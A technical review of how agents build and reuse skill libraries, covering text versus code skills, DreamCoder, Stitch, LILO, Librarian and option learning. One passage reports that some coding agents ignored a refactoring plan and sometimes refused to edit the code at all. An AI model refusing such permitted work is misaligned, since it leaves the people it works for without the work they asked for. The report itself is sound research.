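In Feng and colleagues' experiments, text skills did better on average than code skills at both sizes. One likely reason is that a model can follow the useful part of a note and ignore the rest, whereas a function runs all its steps. The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose success rate as a whole-task agent on AppWorld fell from 27.3% without skills to 1.0% with code skills. With those code skills, it called a stored function once and stopped within two steps in 69%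 of tasks, compared with 0.2% both without skills and with subtask code skills.

Text skills also tended to have more general descriptions than code skills, and on KramaBench many of these descriptions left out the topic of the original question. This made text skills harder to find from the tasks that produced them. About 76% of whole-task text skills passed a test of whether they could be found this way, compared with 88% of code skills. However, text skills transferred better to other tasks.

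Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception. As a subtask agent on AppWorld, it scored 68.3% without skills, 72.4% with text skills and 77.5% with code skills, the highest score of any model there. Code also beat text for Gemini on OfficeBench (48.7% to 46.0%), but not on KramaBench, where both kinds of skill did worse than none. Size mattered more than form even for Gemini, which scored 68.1% on AppWorld as a whole-task agent without skills, 58.0% with text skills and 52.3% with code skills.

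Feng and colleagues found no significant correlation across the eleven models between a model's success without skills and its gain from code over text. However, Gemini was the only strong model in the comparison, since the next-best model on AppWorld solved only 27.3% of the tasks as a subtask agent without skills. Four weaker models also did slightly better with subtask code than with subtask text on AppWorld, by at most 1.2 points.

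The comparison also used code that wasn't checked for correctness. The system removed functions that failed to load, but kept those that ran and did the wrong thing. Text might not do better than code if the builder tests each function before storing it.

### Scoring a skill before using it

Feng and colleagues also propose a score that a builder can compute from the skill descriptions and a list of tasks, without running the agent. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the skill's vector and that of task $j$, which is close to 1 for texts with very similar meanings. The score has two parts. Specificity asks whether the skill is close to at least one real task:

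$$\text{specificity}(s) = \Pr\left[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i, t_k)\right]$$

Here $t_i$ and $t_k$ are two random tasks from the benchmark, so this is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks are to each other.

Abstractness asks how evenly the skill's relevance is spread over the tasks:

$$\text{abstractness}(s) = \frac{\exp H(p)}{N}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{c_j/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/0.1}}$$

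The formula on the right turns the $N$ similarities into shares $p$ that add up to 1. $H(p)$ is the entropy of these shares, and $\exp H(p)$ is roughly the number of tasks the skill is relevant to. The utility of a skill is its specificity times its abstractness.

Take four errands for the robot, and suppose the six pairs of errands have similarities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The table scores three possible notes with made-up similarities to the errands:

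| Skill | Similarity to the four errands | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the brass key from the third room" | 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| "Cross a room to its east door" | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "Work carefully" | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The second note's highest similarity is 0.60, higher than that of five of the six pairs, so its specificity is 5/6. Its four shares are 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. Their entropy is 1.28, which gives $e^{1.28} \approx 3.6$ tasks out of 4. The brass-key note matches one errand perfectly but is relevant to hardly any others, while "Work carefully" is equally relevant to all of them because it isn't close to any.

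In Feng and colleagues' experiments, agents succeeded more often when they retrieved skills with higher utility. When tasks were sorted into ten groups by the average utility of the retrieved skills, the rank correlation between utility and success was 0.98 for the whole-task agent and 0.95 for the subtask agent. Part of this correlation may come from differences between the benchmarks, since both utility and success were lowest on AppWorld and highest on KramaBench.

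A better test changes the library and keeps the tasks the same. Feng and colleagues split each library at its median utility and reran the whole-task agent with only the upper or only the lower half. The agent retrieved the same number of skills per task either way. The results below are success rates in percent for two models, averaged over text and code:

| Benchmark | Library | Upper half | Lower half |
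|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Whole-task skills | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| AppWorld | Subtask skills | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| OfficeBench | Whole-task skills | 30.3 | 26.0 |
| OfficeBench | Subtask skills | 34.0 | 31.5 |
| KramaBench | Whole-task skills | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| KramaBench | Subtask skills | 46.7 | 45.8 |

The upper half did better in all six comparisons, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each is an independent coin flip. But the confidence intervals overlap in five of them, and the difference was less than a point for subtask skills on two of the benchmarks. The score seems more useful for cleaning up a library of whole-task skills than for improving a library whose skills are already the right size. The score also requires descriptions of future tasks. Feng and colleagues had the benchmark's own task list, but a builder has to use past tasks and hope that future ones are similar.

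### What a sub-program can see

An option can do more than a macro because its moves depend on the state, but this helps on a new task only if the state is described in terms that still apply there. Suppose the robot learned to cross a room from a table of map coordinates, with entries like "at column 3, row 4, move east". In another building, column 3, row 4 might have a wall on its east side.

Ravindran and Barto developed relativised options in 2002 and 2003. The agent stores a single compact version of a subtask and a way to translate its current situation into that version. For example, a robot that has learned to leave rooms by an east door could leave a room with a west door by looking up the mirror image of its position and mirroring the move. In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) point out that finding the compact version takes a lot of computation, and that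 the option carries over to a new task only if the agent can work out the right translation.

Konidaris and Barto instead gave the learner two descriptions of each situation. Problem-space contains what the agent needs to solve the current task, such as its position on a map, and can change completely between tasks. Agent-space contains signals that mean the same thing in every task, such as the readings of a laser range finder. The high-level policy uses problem-space and the options use agent-space, so an option that moves towards the nearest door by range finder can work in a building the robot has never mapped.

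Konidaris and Barto tested options learned from sensor readings in randomly generated worlds made of rooms with locked doors. To leave a room, the robot had to press the lock, and in some rooms it had to pick up a key first. Twelve light sensors, three on each side, detected open doors (red), keys (green) and locks (blue). The robot learned three options: pick up a key, unlock a door, and walk through a door. They compared it with a robot that learned options from map positions and had to relearn them in every world. They also gave another robot perfect options from the start, as an upper limit.

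Without practice in other worlds, the robot with sensor-based options learned about as slowly as a robot with no options. After one practice world, it learned much faster than the robot with map-based options. With more practice worlds, up to ten, it came close to the robot with perfect options, although it had never practised in the test world. Robots that learned both kinds of option did better than those with sensor-based options alone. Konidaris and Barto suggest this is because map-based options are quicker to learn from scratch and can be exact for one room, while sensor-based options are approximate but reusable.

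Konidaris and Barto did the hardest part themselves, choosing the sensors and the three events that ended the options. They say researchers have much more experience designing problem-spaces than agent-spaces.

### Describing a state by what will happen next

In research that ended in 2021, Vereecken and colleagues replaced hand-picked sensors with predictions. They describe a state by predicting, for each possible sequence of actions, the events that matter for rewards, such as gaining a piece of wood. Two states in different tasks count as the same if all these predictions agree, even if their coordinates differ.

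An optimal policy for one task is provably also optimal in another wherever the two tasks' states match, under two conditions. Both tasks must reward the same events in the same way, and in both, a fixed plan must do as well as reacting at each step. The second condition always holds for tasks without randomness.

To measure how much tasks overlap, one experiment generated all 660 tasks on six-cell grids with one goal and up to two obstacles. The only event was reaching the goal, and each state's description covered all 5,460 sequences of up to six moves. The 2,544 states had only 370 different descriptions. Much of this reduction came from tasks identical apart from the starting cell. Tasks that looked alike but had different obstacles often had no state in common.

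Vereecken and colleagues get more overlap by limiting the predictions to a few moves. With three moves, only 217 descriptions remain, so a policy learned for one of them applies to more states. But two states that look the same over three moves may need different actions, so the policy may no longer be optimal. They therefore use short predictions only inside options, which handle a small part of the task, and let the high-level policy see the full state.

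In one set of experiments, Vereecken and colleagues used an agent on a 4 × 4 grid that gathered wood and stone, made a handle and a head, and combined them into a hammer. They learned options from solutions to training tasks and report that these options made learning considerably faster on new tasks. However, a perfect source supplied the predictions, and they did not count the time spent on the training tasks. With $|A|$ available actions, the number of action sequences also grows as $|A|^k$ for $k$ steps, so a robot with four actions would need about 17 million predictions to look twelve steps ahead. An agent that has to learn its own predictions may therefore gain much less.

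### Passing objects from one policy to another

Shared features indicate where a sub-program is, but not which object it should work on. A policy for putting one block on another is much more useful if its caller can specify the two blocks. *On Policy Reuse* (Bonet, Drexler and Geffner, 2024) presents a language in which one policy can call another and specify the objects it should act on.

The language has rules of the form "in this memory state, if this condition holds, do this and go to that memory state". A rule can perform an action, call another policy, or load an object into a register, which is a memory slot that holds one object. Features can then refer to "the block directly above the one in register 0" without naming a specific block. When one policy calls another, the system saves the caller's registers and the memory state where the caller should resume, runs the called policy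 until none of its rules applies, and then restores what it saved. The called policy returns no value, so it can affect the caller only by changing the world.

Bonet and colleagues use three main policies to build any arrangement of blocks. `on(X, Y)` puts block X on block Y, `tower(O, X)` builds a tower upwards from X, and `blocks(O)` starts a tower from the lowest block that is out of place. The input O lists which block should end up on which. A robot hand can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

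Suppose b is on the table with a on top of it and d on top of a, while c stands alone. The goal is to have a on b and b on c, with c on the table. The call `blocks(O)` then runs as follows, with each stack written from bottom to top:

| Step | Running policy | What happens | Stacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `blocks(O)` | loads b, the lowest block out of place, and calls `tower(O, b)` | b-a-d, c |
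| 2 | `tower(O, b)` | loads b; b belongs on c, so it calls `on(b, c)` | b-a-d, c |
| 3 | `on(b, c)` | b has blocks on top, so it loads b into register 0, then moves register 1 up from a to d | b-a-d, c |
| 4 | `on(b, c)` | puts d on the table | b-a, c, d |
| 5 | `on(b, c)` | loads a into register 1 and puts a on the table | a, b, c, d |
| 6 | `on(b, c)` | b and c are both clear, so it puts b on c and returns | c-b, a, d |
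| 7 | `tower(O, b)` | has b in its register again; a belongs on b, so it calls `tower(O, a)` | c-b, a, d |
| 8 | `tower(O, a)` | loads a and calls `on(a, b)` | c-b, a, d |
| 9 | `on(a, b)` | both blocks are clear, so it puts a on b and returns | c-b-a, d |
| 10 | `tower`, then `blocks` | nothing belongs on a and no block is out of place, so all calls end | c-b-a, d |

`on` ran twice with different blocks. In step 7, `tower` could continue from b because the system had kept its register separate from those `on` used. The same policies work for towers of any height because no rule mentions a particular block or number of blocks.

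Registers also limit the extra choices that a parameter adds, such as which object to pass to `fetch(object)`. The calling rule considers only objects that fit a description, such as "the block that belongs on top of this one", and there is often only one. This shifts work to computing the descriptions. "The lowest block out of place" takes some work to compute, although Bonet and colleagues show that it can be found with a register that starts at any misplaced block and moves down until the block underneath is in the right place.

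Bonet and colleagues wrote these policies by hand and did not address how to learn them. They argue that a learner could start with `on` and build up to `tower` and `blocks`. They say most hierarchical reinforcement learning instead trains a policy and its sub-policies together and passes little information between them.

### Filling in the inputs on an unfamiliar website

Web agents have the same problem with buttons and text boxes. A skill for posting a message on one site won't work on other sites if it refers to a particular text box, because that box doesn't exist there. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillMigrator, which stores a skill's steps with named blanks, a list of synonyms for each blank, and a sketch of the layout of the page where the skill was learned.

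On a new page, SkillMigrator ranks stored skills by how well their text matches the subtask and how well their layout matches the page. If the best match is good enough, it takes values for the skill's blanks from the user's request and pairs each blank with a text box or button with a similar name. In one example, a skill learned by posting to a forum fills in a product review on a shop's admin page. The title goes in a box called "Summary" and the body in one called "Review". If no skill matches well, the language model chooses the next action itself.

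He and colleagues compared SkillMigrator with PolySkill, which shares skills only between sites of the same kind, and with an agent that had no skills. All used GPT-4.1. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites. The Mind2Web results are for kinds of site that were not in the training data, and both skill systems could add skills during that test. Actions are the average number of actions the language model had to choose in successful attempts:

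| System | WebArena success | WebArena actions | Mind2Web success | Mind2Web actions | Mind2Web skill reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 38.5% | 6.5 | 62.3% | 8.0 | none |
| PolySkill | 49.3% | 5.9 | 63.4% | 6.9 | 31.0% |
| SkillMigrator | 45.7% | 5.4 | 63.0% | 6.2 | 35.4% |

SkillMigrator reused more skills and needed fewer actions than PolySkill on WebArena, but it solved 3.6 points fewer tasks. The action count can mislead because it leaves out failed attempts, so a system that fails on long tasks will have a lower average than one that solves them. On new kinds of site, skills barely changed the success rate. GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, and it agreed with human judges about 85% of the time. When He and colleagues fixed the libraries before the test, both systems did worse than the agent without skills, with 59.4% for SkillMigrator and 60.1% for PolySkill.

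Page layout was the most important input for choosing a skill. When SkillMigrator ranked skills by text alone, its success rate on WebArena fell from 45.7% to 39.2%, close to the agent's 38.5% without skills. When it ranked them by layout alone, the rate stayed within 0.6 points of the full system's.

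## Extracting functions from solved programs

Bonet and colleagues wrote `on`, `tower` and `blocks` by hand. If a builder already has programs that solve some tasks, an algorithm can do part of this work by proposing code that several programs share as candidate functions. Most recent research on this idea builds on DreamCoder, the system that sorted lists with five library calls.

### DreamCoder's cycle

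DreamCoder starts with a simple programming language and, typically, 100 to 200 tasks from one domain. In list processing, a task is a set of examples such as [7 2 3] → [4 3 8] and [3 8] → [9 4]. A correct program for this one reverses the list and adds one to each number. The system then repeats three phases, which Ellis and colleagues named after waking and sleeping:

1. In the wake phase, DreamCoder takes a batch of tasks and tries out programs on each of them until time runs out. A neural network looks at the examples and decides which programs to try first. The system keeps up to five working programs per task.
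2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for a function that would make those programs shorter, adds it to the library and rewrites the programs with it. It continues until no further function improves the score.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network on two kinds of material in equal parts: tasks it has solved, and random tasks that it makes up by assembling library functions into programs and running them.

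The made-up tasks are needed because 200 real ones are far too few to train a neural network. They also improve as the library grows, since random programs made of useful functions look more like real solutions. A larger library adds choices to the search, but the network offsets this by assigning most of them a low probability.

The abstraction phase can find shared code even when the programs don't look alike. Suppose the language has no ready-made way to apply an operation to a whole list, and the wake phase has found these two programs:

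```
double_all(list)
    if the list is empty, return the empty list
    return (first + first), followed by double_all(rest)

subtract_one_from_all(list)
    if the list is empty, return the empty list
    return (first - 1), followed by subtract_one_from_all(rest)
```

The part that differs sits in the middle of each program, so copying out identical pieces gets almost nothing. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program in many equivalent ways. One of the rewrites moves the operation on `first` out of the loop and passes it in as an input, and then both programs contain the same function:

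```
map(f, list)
    if the list is empty, return the empty list
    return f(first), followed by map(f, rest)
```

This example has about $10^{14}$ possible rewrites, even with a limit on how much a rewrite may differ from the original. Ellis and colleagues designed a data structure that stores parts shared by many rewrites only once. It represents all the rewrites with about a million nodes and takes minutes to build, while listing them one by one would take centuries.

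### What a function has to save

To choose functions, DreamCoder needs a score for a library. Let $X$ be the set of tasks, $L$ a library, and $\rho$ a program that solves task $x$. The abstraction phase looks for

$$L^* = \arg\max_L \; P[L] \prod_{x \in X} \max_{\rho} \; P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L]$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the rewrites of the solution found for $x$. $P[L]$ is larger for shorter libraries. $P[x \mid \rho]$ is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it doesn't. $P[\rho \mid L]$ is the chance of getting the program by picking library functions at random, so it is larger for programs that need few picks.

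Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums and the probabilities into lengths:

$$L^* = \arg\min_L \; \Big( \text{length of } L \; + \sum_{x \in X} \text{length of the shortest solution to } x \text{ written with } L \Big)$$

The best library minimizes the combined length of the library and all the solutions. A function belongs in it if it shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library.

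Suppose several programs share a fragment made of 8 symbols plus one part that varies. Storing the fragment as a function takes 9 symbols, 8 for the fixed part and 1 for the parameter. Each program has to spell out the varying part either way, so each use replaces 8 symbols with a one-symbol call and saves 7. If the function is used once, the total code is 2 symbols longer than before, but if it is used twice, the total is 5 symbols shorter.

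In general, a fragment of $s$ symbols with $k$ parameters and $u$ uses gains $u(s-1) - (s+k)$. With one parameter:

| Length of fragment | 1 use | 2 uses | 3 uses | 4 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 symbols | −2 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| 20 symbols | −2 | 17 | 36 | 55 |

The rule rejects any function that would be used only once, however long it is. It therefore rejects the kind of whole-task skill that hurt the agents of Feng and colleagues, unless the same code appears in a second task. Short fragments have to recur more often to be accepted.

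DreamCoder's actual score weights each symbol by the negative logarithm of its probability, so common functions add less to the total than rare ones. The 2021 version, by Ellis and colleagues, also adds a fixed penalty for each library function and multiplies the library's length by an adjustable weight. If a library symbol counted twice as much as a symbol in a solution, the 8-symbol fragment would need three uses to save more than it adds.

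### How much the library contributed

The best-known result comes from text editing, where the system sees an example such as "Alan Turing" → "A.T." and must write a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. Before training, it solved 3.7% of the problems within ten minutes, with a mean search time of 235 seconds. After training, it solved 79.6%, with a mean search time of 40 seconds.

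The number of problems solved rose from 4 to 86. The two search times cover only solved problems, so the first is an average over four problems, presumably among the easiest. With an hour and eight processors per problem, the best competitor in 2017 solved 82.4% and DreamCoder solved 84.3%. The competition supplied a separate hand-written library for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

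These figures don't separate the library from the network, since DreamCoder trained both at once. The clearest separation is in a study of its direct predecessor, EC2, which has the same three steps but a simpler way of finding functions. Ellis, Morales and colleagues, in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (2018), removed one component at a time and measured the percentage of test tasks solved:

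| Version of EC2 | List processing | Text editing | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library and network | 94 | 74 | 84 |
| Library, no network | 79 | 43 | 75 |
| Library of exact fragments, no network | 71 | 30 | 62 |
| Network, no library | 35 | 33 | 38 |
| Neither, but with learned frequencies for the built-in functions | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Neither | 37 | 4 | 37 |

Removing the library lowered scores by 41 to 59 points, and removing the network lowered them by 9 to 31. On lists and curves, the network did not help without a library. The third row shows a version that could store only exact pieces of code, with no blanks to fill in. Allowing blanks raised scores by 8 to 13 points.

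The fifth row shows a simpler version that adds no functions and only learns how often to try each built-in one. On lists, this raised the score from 37% to 62%, so more than half of the library-only version's gain there didn't require new functions. It didn't help with text editing or curve fitting.

Ellis and colleagues report that the full DreamCoder system solved nearly all the test tasks in two domains, drawing pictures and building block towers. With either the new functions or the network removed, it never solved more than 60% of them. They also found a correlation of 0.79 between the depth of a library (how many layers of functions call other functions) and the share of tasks solved. This is weaker evidence for deep libraries than it looks, because the data points are successive cycles of the same training runs, and both quantities tend to rise during training.

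DreamCoder's rewriting step mattered most when the starting language was very bare. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than the operations of 1959 Lisp and solved all 20 introductory programming exercises after about five days on 64 processors, with a library of 11 functions. EC2 learned 14 functions that were less general and failed the harder exercises. On 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, where both systems started with `map` and similar functions, DreamCoder solved an average of 84.3% over five runs and EC2 an average of 81.1% over three.

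Both systems need some training tasks that are easy enough to solve in the starting language, and the functions extracted from their solutions have to be useful for the harder tasks. For example, Ellis and colleagues say that combining easy list tasks with hard graph tasks would not work.

### Finding functions faster

DreamCoder's rewriting step takes so much memory and time that it can't handle long programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2023), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present a tool called Stitch that skips the rewriting and builds the new function directly, one piece at a time. Take three small programs (the second applies its formula to every number in a list):

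```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
map over the list:  3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

The best function here is `3 + a * b`, which fits once in each program. Stitch finds it by starting from a blank and filling it in a little at a time, going from `? + ?` to `3 + ?` to `3 + ? * ?`. A function's score is roughly the number of symbols in it, not counting parameters, times the number of places where it fits, which favors functions that are both long and common. `3 + a * b` has three symbols and fits in three places, so it scores 9. The more general `3 + a` fits in four places but has only two symbols, so it scores 8.

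Stitch is fast because it can rule out most candidates before finishing them, without ever discarding the best function. Filling in a blank makes a candidate more specific, so it never matches any new places. At each matching place, the finished function can't be longer than the code already there. The total length of the code at all the matching places is therefore an upper limit on the score. For example, the unfinished candidate `2 + ?` matches `2 + 4` and `2 + 1`, which have three symbols each, so nothing that begins this way can score more than 6. Once Stitch has found a function that scores 9, it drops every candidate that begins this way.

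After finding each new function, Stitch rewrites all the programs to use it and searches again, so later functions can call earlier ones. Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder's abstraction phase on the same programs. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed the programs about as well or better. It processed collections of a few hundred programs, with average lengths of 76 to 189 symbols, in seconds to minutes. DreamCoder's algorithm could not handle even the simplest of those collections.

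However, Stitch compares programs as they are written, so it treats `x + 1` and `1 + x` as different code. In the `map` example, it would work only if both programs were written in the same style. Bowers and colleagues show that a builder can combine Stitch with a rewriting method where such differences matter.

### Adding natural language

DreamCoder and Stitch have no information about a task beyond its examples. People who write libraries usually know what the task is about and have words for its parts. An instruction such as "draw a large hexagon next to a small pentagon" already outlines the program, and it suggests that a function for drawing polygons of any size would be useful.

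LAPS, a 2021 extension of DreamCoder, uses written task descriptions during training. It learns which words go with which pieces of code, and this affects which functions it chooses and the order in which it searches. It solved more tasks than DreamCoder in string editing, image composition and reasoning about scenes, even when the test tasks had no descriptions.

LILO (2023) uses a language model to propose programs alongside a conventional search, and Stitch to extract the functions the programs share. The language model then gives each function a readable name, a description and examples of its use. These labels improved results, because a language model struggles to use a function whose name is an arbitrary number. LILO solved more complex tasks than DreamCoder on three benchmarks. Part of that difference comes from the language model's knowledge of programming, which DreamCoder lacks,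 so the comparison doesn't isolate the library's value.

### Tasks that make reuse easy

The test tasks may have made these systems look more capable than they are. Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) point out in *AbstractBeam* that the domains used to test DreamCoder contain clusters of tasks that differ in a single parameter, such as adding 1 or adding 2 to every number. Solutions within a cluster differ only in that number, so the shared function is easy to find and certain to be useful again. The list tasks used for EC2 fit this description, with names like `drop-3`, `rotate-2` and `keep-mod-5`.

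Zenkner and colleagues tested library learning on tasks that other researchers had assembled for LambdaBeam, a synthesizer without a library. The set has 100 handwritten and 100 automatically generated tasks about lists of integers. Their system, AbstractBeam, adds Stitch to LambdaBeam, with two rules to exclude useless functions. A function must contain at least two symbols other than variables and occur in the solutions to at least two tasks.

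A loop illustrates the expected benefit. LambdaBeam builds a program from the inside out, and a neural network picks the inputs for each operation. For a loop over a list, the network has to choose a start and an end. With five plausible values for each, LambdaBeam may have to run 25 candidates even if every other choice is right. If the library already contains "loop over the whole list", one candidate is enough.

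AbstractBeam solved significantly more of the list tasks than LambdaBeam ($p < 0.05$) and needed less time and fewer candidates, so library learning can help on tasks that nobody designed to reward it. The result may not extend far beyond lists, because list programs are full of loops over whole lists, whoever writes the tasks. Zenkner and colleagues also had less computing power than LambdaBeam's developers and trained both systems for a shorter time, and a library may matter less to a fully trained network. Each new function added 100 seconds to the 1,000 that the system spent generating training data in every cycle.

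### Compressing the past or the future

All of these systems choose functions by how well they shorten existing programs, but the builder wants functions that will shorten future ones. The two goals coincide if future tasks resemble past ones, as they did in most tests of DreamCoder, which split one set of tasks into training and test halves. Text editing was a partial exception, because DreamCoder trained on generated tasks and was tested on competition problems. In practice, the mix of tasks can change while the library is growing.

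Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, studied whether people look ahead when they decide what to keep. They score a set of stored pieces, which they call helpers, by

$$\text{savings}(H, P) = \sum_{h \in H} |h| \times \text{occ}(h, P)$$

where $|h|$ is the size of helper $h$ and $\text{occ}(h, P)$ is the number of programs in $P$ that contain it, leaving out cases where it is only part of another helper. A retrospective learner puts the programs it has seen so far into $P$. A prospective learner uses the programs for the whole sequence of tasks, including those still to come. It can't know these, so it maximises the expected savings given what it has seen. The formula has no charge for storage, so a comparison between learners is fair only if they keep about the same number of helpers.

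Suppose the solutions to four upcoming tasks each use one operation to combine the same hidden piece, of size 4, with one other shape. After the first task, the learner has one program of size 6. Storing the whole program scores $6 \times 1 = 6$ and storing the hidden piece scores $4 \times 1 = 4$, so a retrospective learner with room for one helper keeps the whole program. Over all four tasks, the hidden piece scores $4 \times 4 = 16$ and the whole program still scores 6.

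The experiments used a puzzle in which people rebuilt black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. They started with six shapes, such as a diagonal or a square outline, and seven operations, such as adding one pattern to another or reflecting it. At any point they could save what they had built as a helper and use it in later puzzles. Everyone saw the patterns in the same order. Experiment 1 had 14 patterns, each made by changing an earlier one, so saving past solutions was a good strategy. Experiment 2 had 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden piece, like the one in the example above, but no pattern was a useful step toward building another.

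Hernandez Cano and colleagues recruited 30 people for each experiment:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns rebuilt correctly | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| New helpers saved per pattern | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Average steps people needed | 3.93 | 4.51 |
| Average steps without any helpers | 8.64 | 9.56 |

The patterns got harder as the experiments went on. In Experiment 1, the number of steps needed without helpers grew by almost one per pattern, but the number people took stayed at about three to five.

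They then gave the same sequences to six algorithms. The one without a library ran out of computing budget at the seventh pattern in Experiment 1 and the ninth in Experiment 2. One that always kept the latest finished solution completed Experiment 1 but failed from the ninth pattern of Experiment 2 onwards. One that kept random intermediate steps failed on the last four patterns of Experiment 1. A retrospective learner modelled on DreamCoder finished both experiments, as did two versions of GPT-5.2 with a low reasoning setting, one of which also saw the earlier patterns.

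Hernandez Cano and colleagues measured how much the most popular human helpers would shorten the solutions to the entire sequence, and compared this with the reduction from helpers an algorithm would pick if it knew all the patterns in advance. In Experiment 1, people and the retrospective learner both came close to this ideal. In Experiment 2, people still came close, but the retrospective learner and both versions of GPT-5.2 fell behind.

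The result supports the objection to backward-looking compression, with some reservations. Experiment 2 was designed to favor looking ahead, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have this structure. The human library also combines the helpers that the most people saved at each point, which filters out individual mistakes, while the retrospective learner got no such averaging. The study doesn't include an algorithm that looks ahead. People may have predicted the coming patterns, or they may have preferred natural-looking pieces that happened to recur.

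An algorithm that looks ahead would need to forecast future tasks, the same difficulty that arose in the break-even calculation. Choosing helpers is hard even without having to forecast. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the single helper that saves the most on known programs is NP-complete, even when every program is a list of symbols of fixed length. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case.

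### Asking language models to write the library

The programs discussed so far have at most a couple of hundred symbols. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, applied the same idea to ordinary Python code. They gave language models a collection of separate programs and asked them to write one shared library and rewrite the programs to use it.

Their score is DreamCoder's with a language model as the ruler. The length of a text is its negative log probability under Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, so predictable code counts as short even if it has many characters. For a library $L$ and rewritten programs $\rho'_n$, the total is

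$$-\log p(L) \; - \sum_n \log p(\rho'_n \mid L)$$

and it becomes infinite if any program passes fewer tests than before. Their method, Librarian, sorts the programs into groups of three with similar code. For each group, OpenAI's o4-mini writes eight alternative rewrites, drawing on library functions from earlier groups where they fit. Librarian keeps the rewrite with the lowest total, or the original code if every rewrite breaks something.

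Kovačič and colleagues compared Librarian with two coding agents on collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems:

| System | Description length, relative to the original | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 1.00 | about 84% |
| Librarian with o4-mini | 0.53 | 90.7% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 0.83 | 74.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.04 | 82.5% |

Librarian throws away any rewrite that does worse on the tests, so its pass rate can't fall. The agents had no such safeguard. Codex shortened the code but broke some of it, and Claude Code kept most of it working but made it slightly longer.

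The agents did worse on whole software projects. On five collections of small projects, with about 200 lines per project, Claude Code's versions had 2.5 to 9.1 times the description length of the originals. When Claude Code planned the changes and Codex implemented them, the range was 1.9 to 3.1 times. On six collections of large projects, Claude Code's versions were 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as the originals. The tests usually still passed, so anyone checking only the tests would not have noticed that the shared library had made the code longer.

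Kovačič and colleagues describe two typical failures. Some agents ignored the refactoring plan and sometimes refused to edit the code at all. The researchers suspect this is because training makes agents put correctness first, and the original code already passed its tests. In other cases, Claude Code wrote a library, imported it in the right place, and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them. The two models involved date from early 2025 and much stronger ones have come out since, so current agents may well avoid these mistakes.

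Code length is only an indirect measure of how reusable a library is. Kovačič and colleagues tested reuse directly on two sets of small problems, drawing simple figures and working with dates. They started with REGAL, an existing method in which a language model extracts functions from solved programs and uses them to solve new problems. They then added Librarian's step of writing several versions and keeping the shortest. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate on new problems rose from 49.3% to 69.9% for drawing and from 90.2% to 94.7% for dates. The modified version also used more model calls to build its library, because it rewrote each group of programs five times, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

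On the contest programs, Librarian wrote about ten functions per collection, and programs called each one 5.2 times on average. But 38% of the functions were used only once, and by the symbol count above, such a function always adds more symbols than it saves. It can still enter the library because Librarian compares whole rewrites, and the shortest of eight may include a function that didn't help. Kovačič and colleagues also had four people choose between pairs of rewrites for 19 sets of problems. The four had co-written the paper but didn't know the scores. Description length predicted their choices better than token count did.

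## Extracting sub-policies from trained agents and reusing them on a new task

Stitch and DreamCoder can find shared functions because programs are text, which an algorithm can compare. A neural policy is a set of weights that turns a state into action probabilities, with no marked boundary between "cross the room" and "pick up the key". To get reusable parts, a developer can look for them in a record of the agent's actions, train them for reuse from the start, or split up the network itself.

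Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used small networks or simulated robots. Their scores are outdated, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

### Options from a few solved tasks

Garcia, Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Learning Reusable Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, start from trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent went through while solving a task. They look for options that would let a high-level policy produce the same trajectories with as few decisions as possible. For a high-level policy $\pi$ and a set of options $O$, they maximise the average over all trajectories $h$ of

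$$\lambda_2 \Pr(h \mid \pi, O) \; - \; \frac{\text{expected number of terminations in } h}{|h|} \; + \; \lambda_1 \cdot \text{diversity}$$

The first term is large when the options reproduce the trajectory. The second counts decisions, since the high-level policy has to choose again each time an option stops. The third grows when the options tend to take different actions in the same states. The objective is similar to DreamCoder's, but it counts decisions instead of symbols. It doesn't penalize the size of the library, so the algorithm adds one option at a time and stops when the next one improves the score too little.

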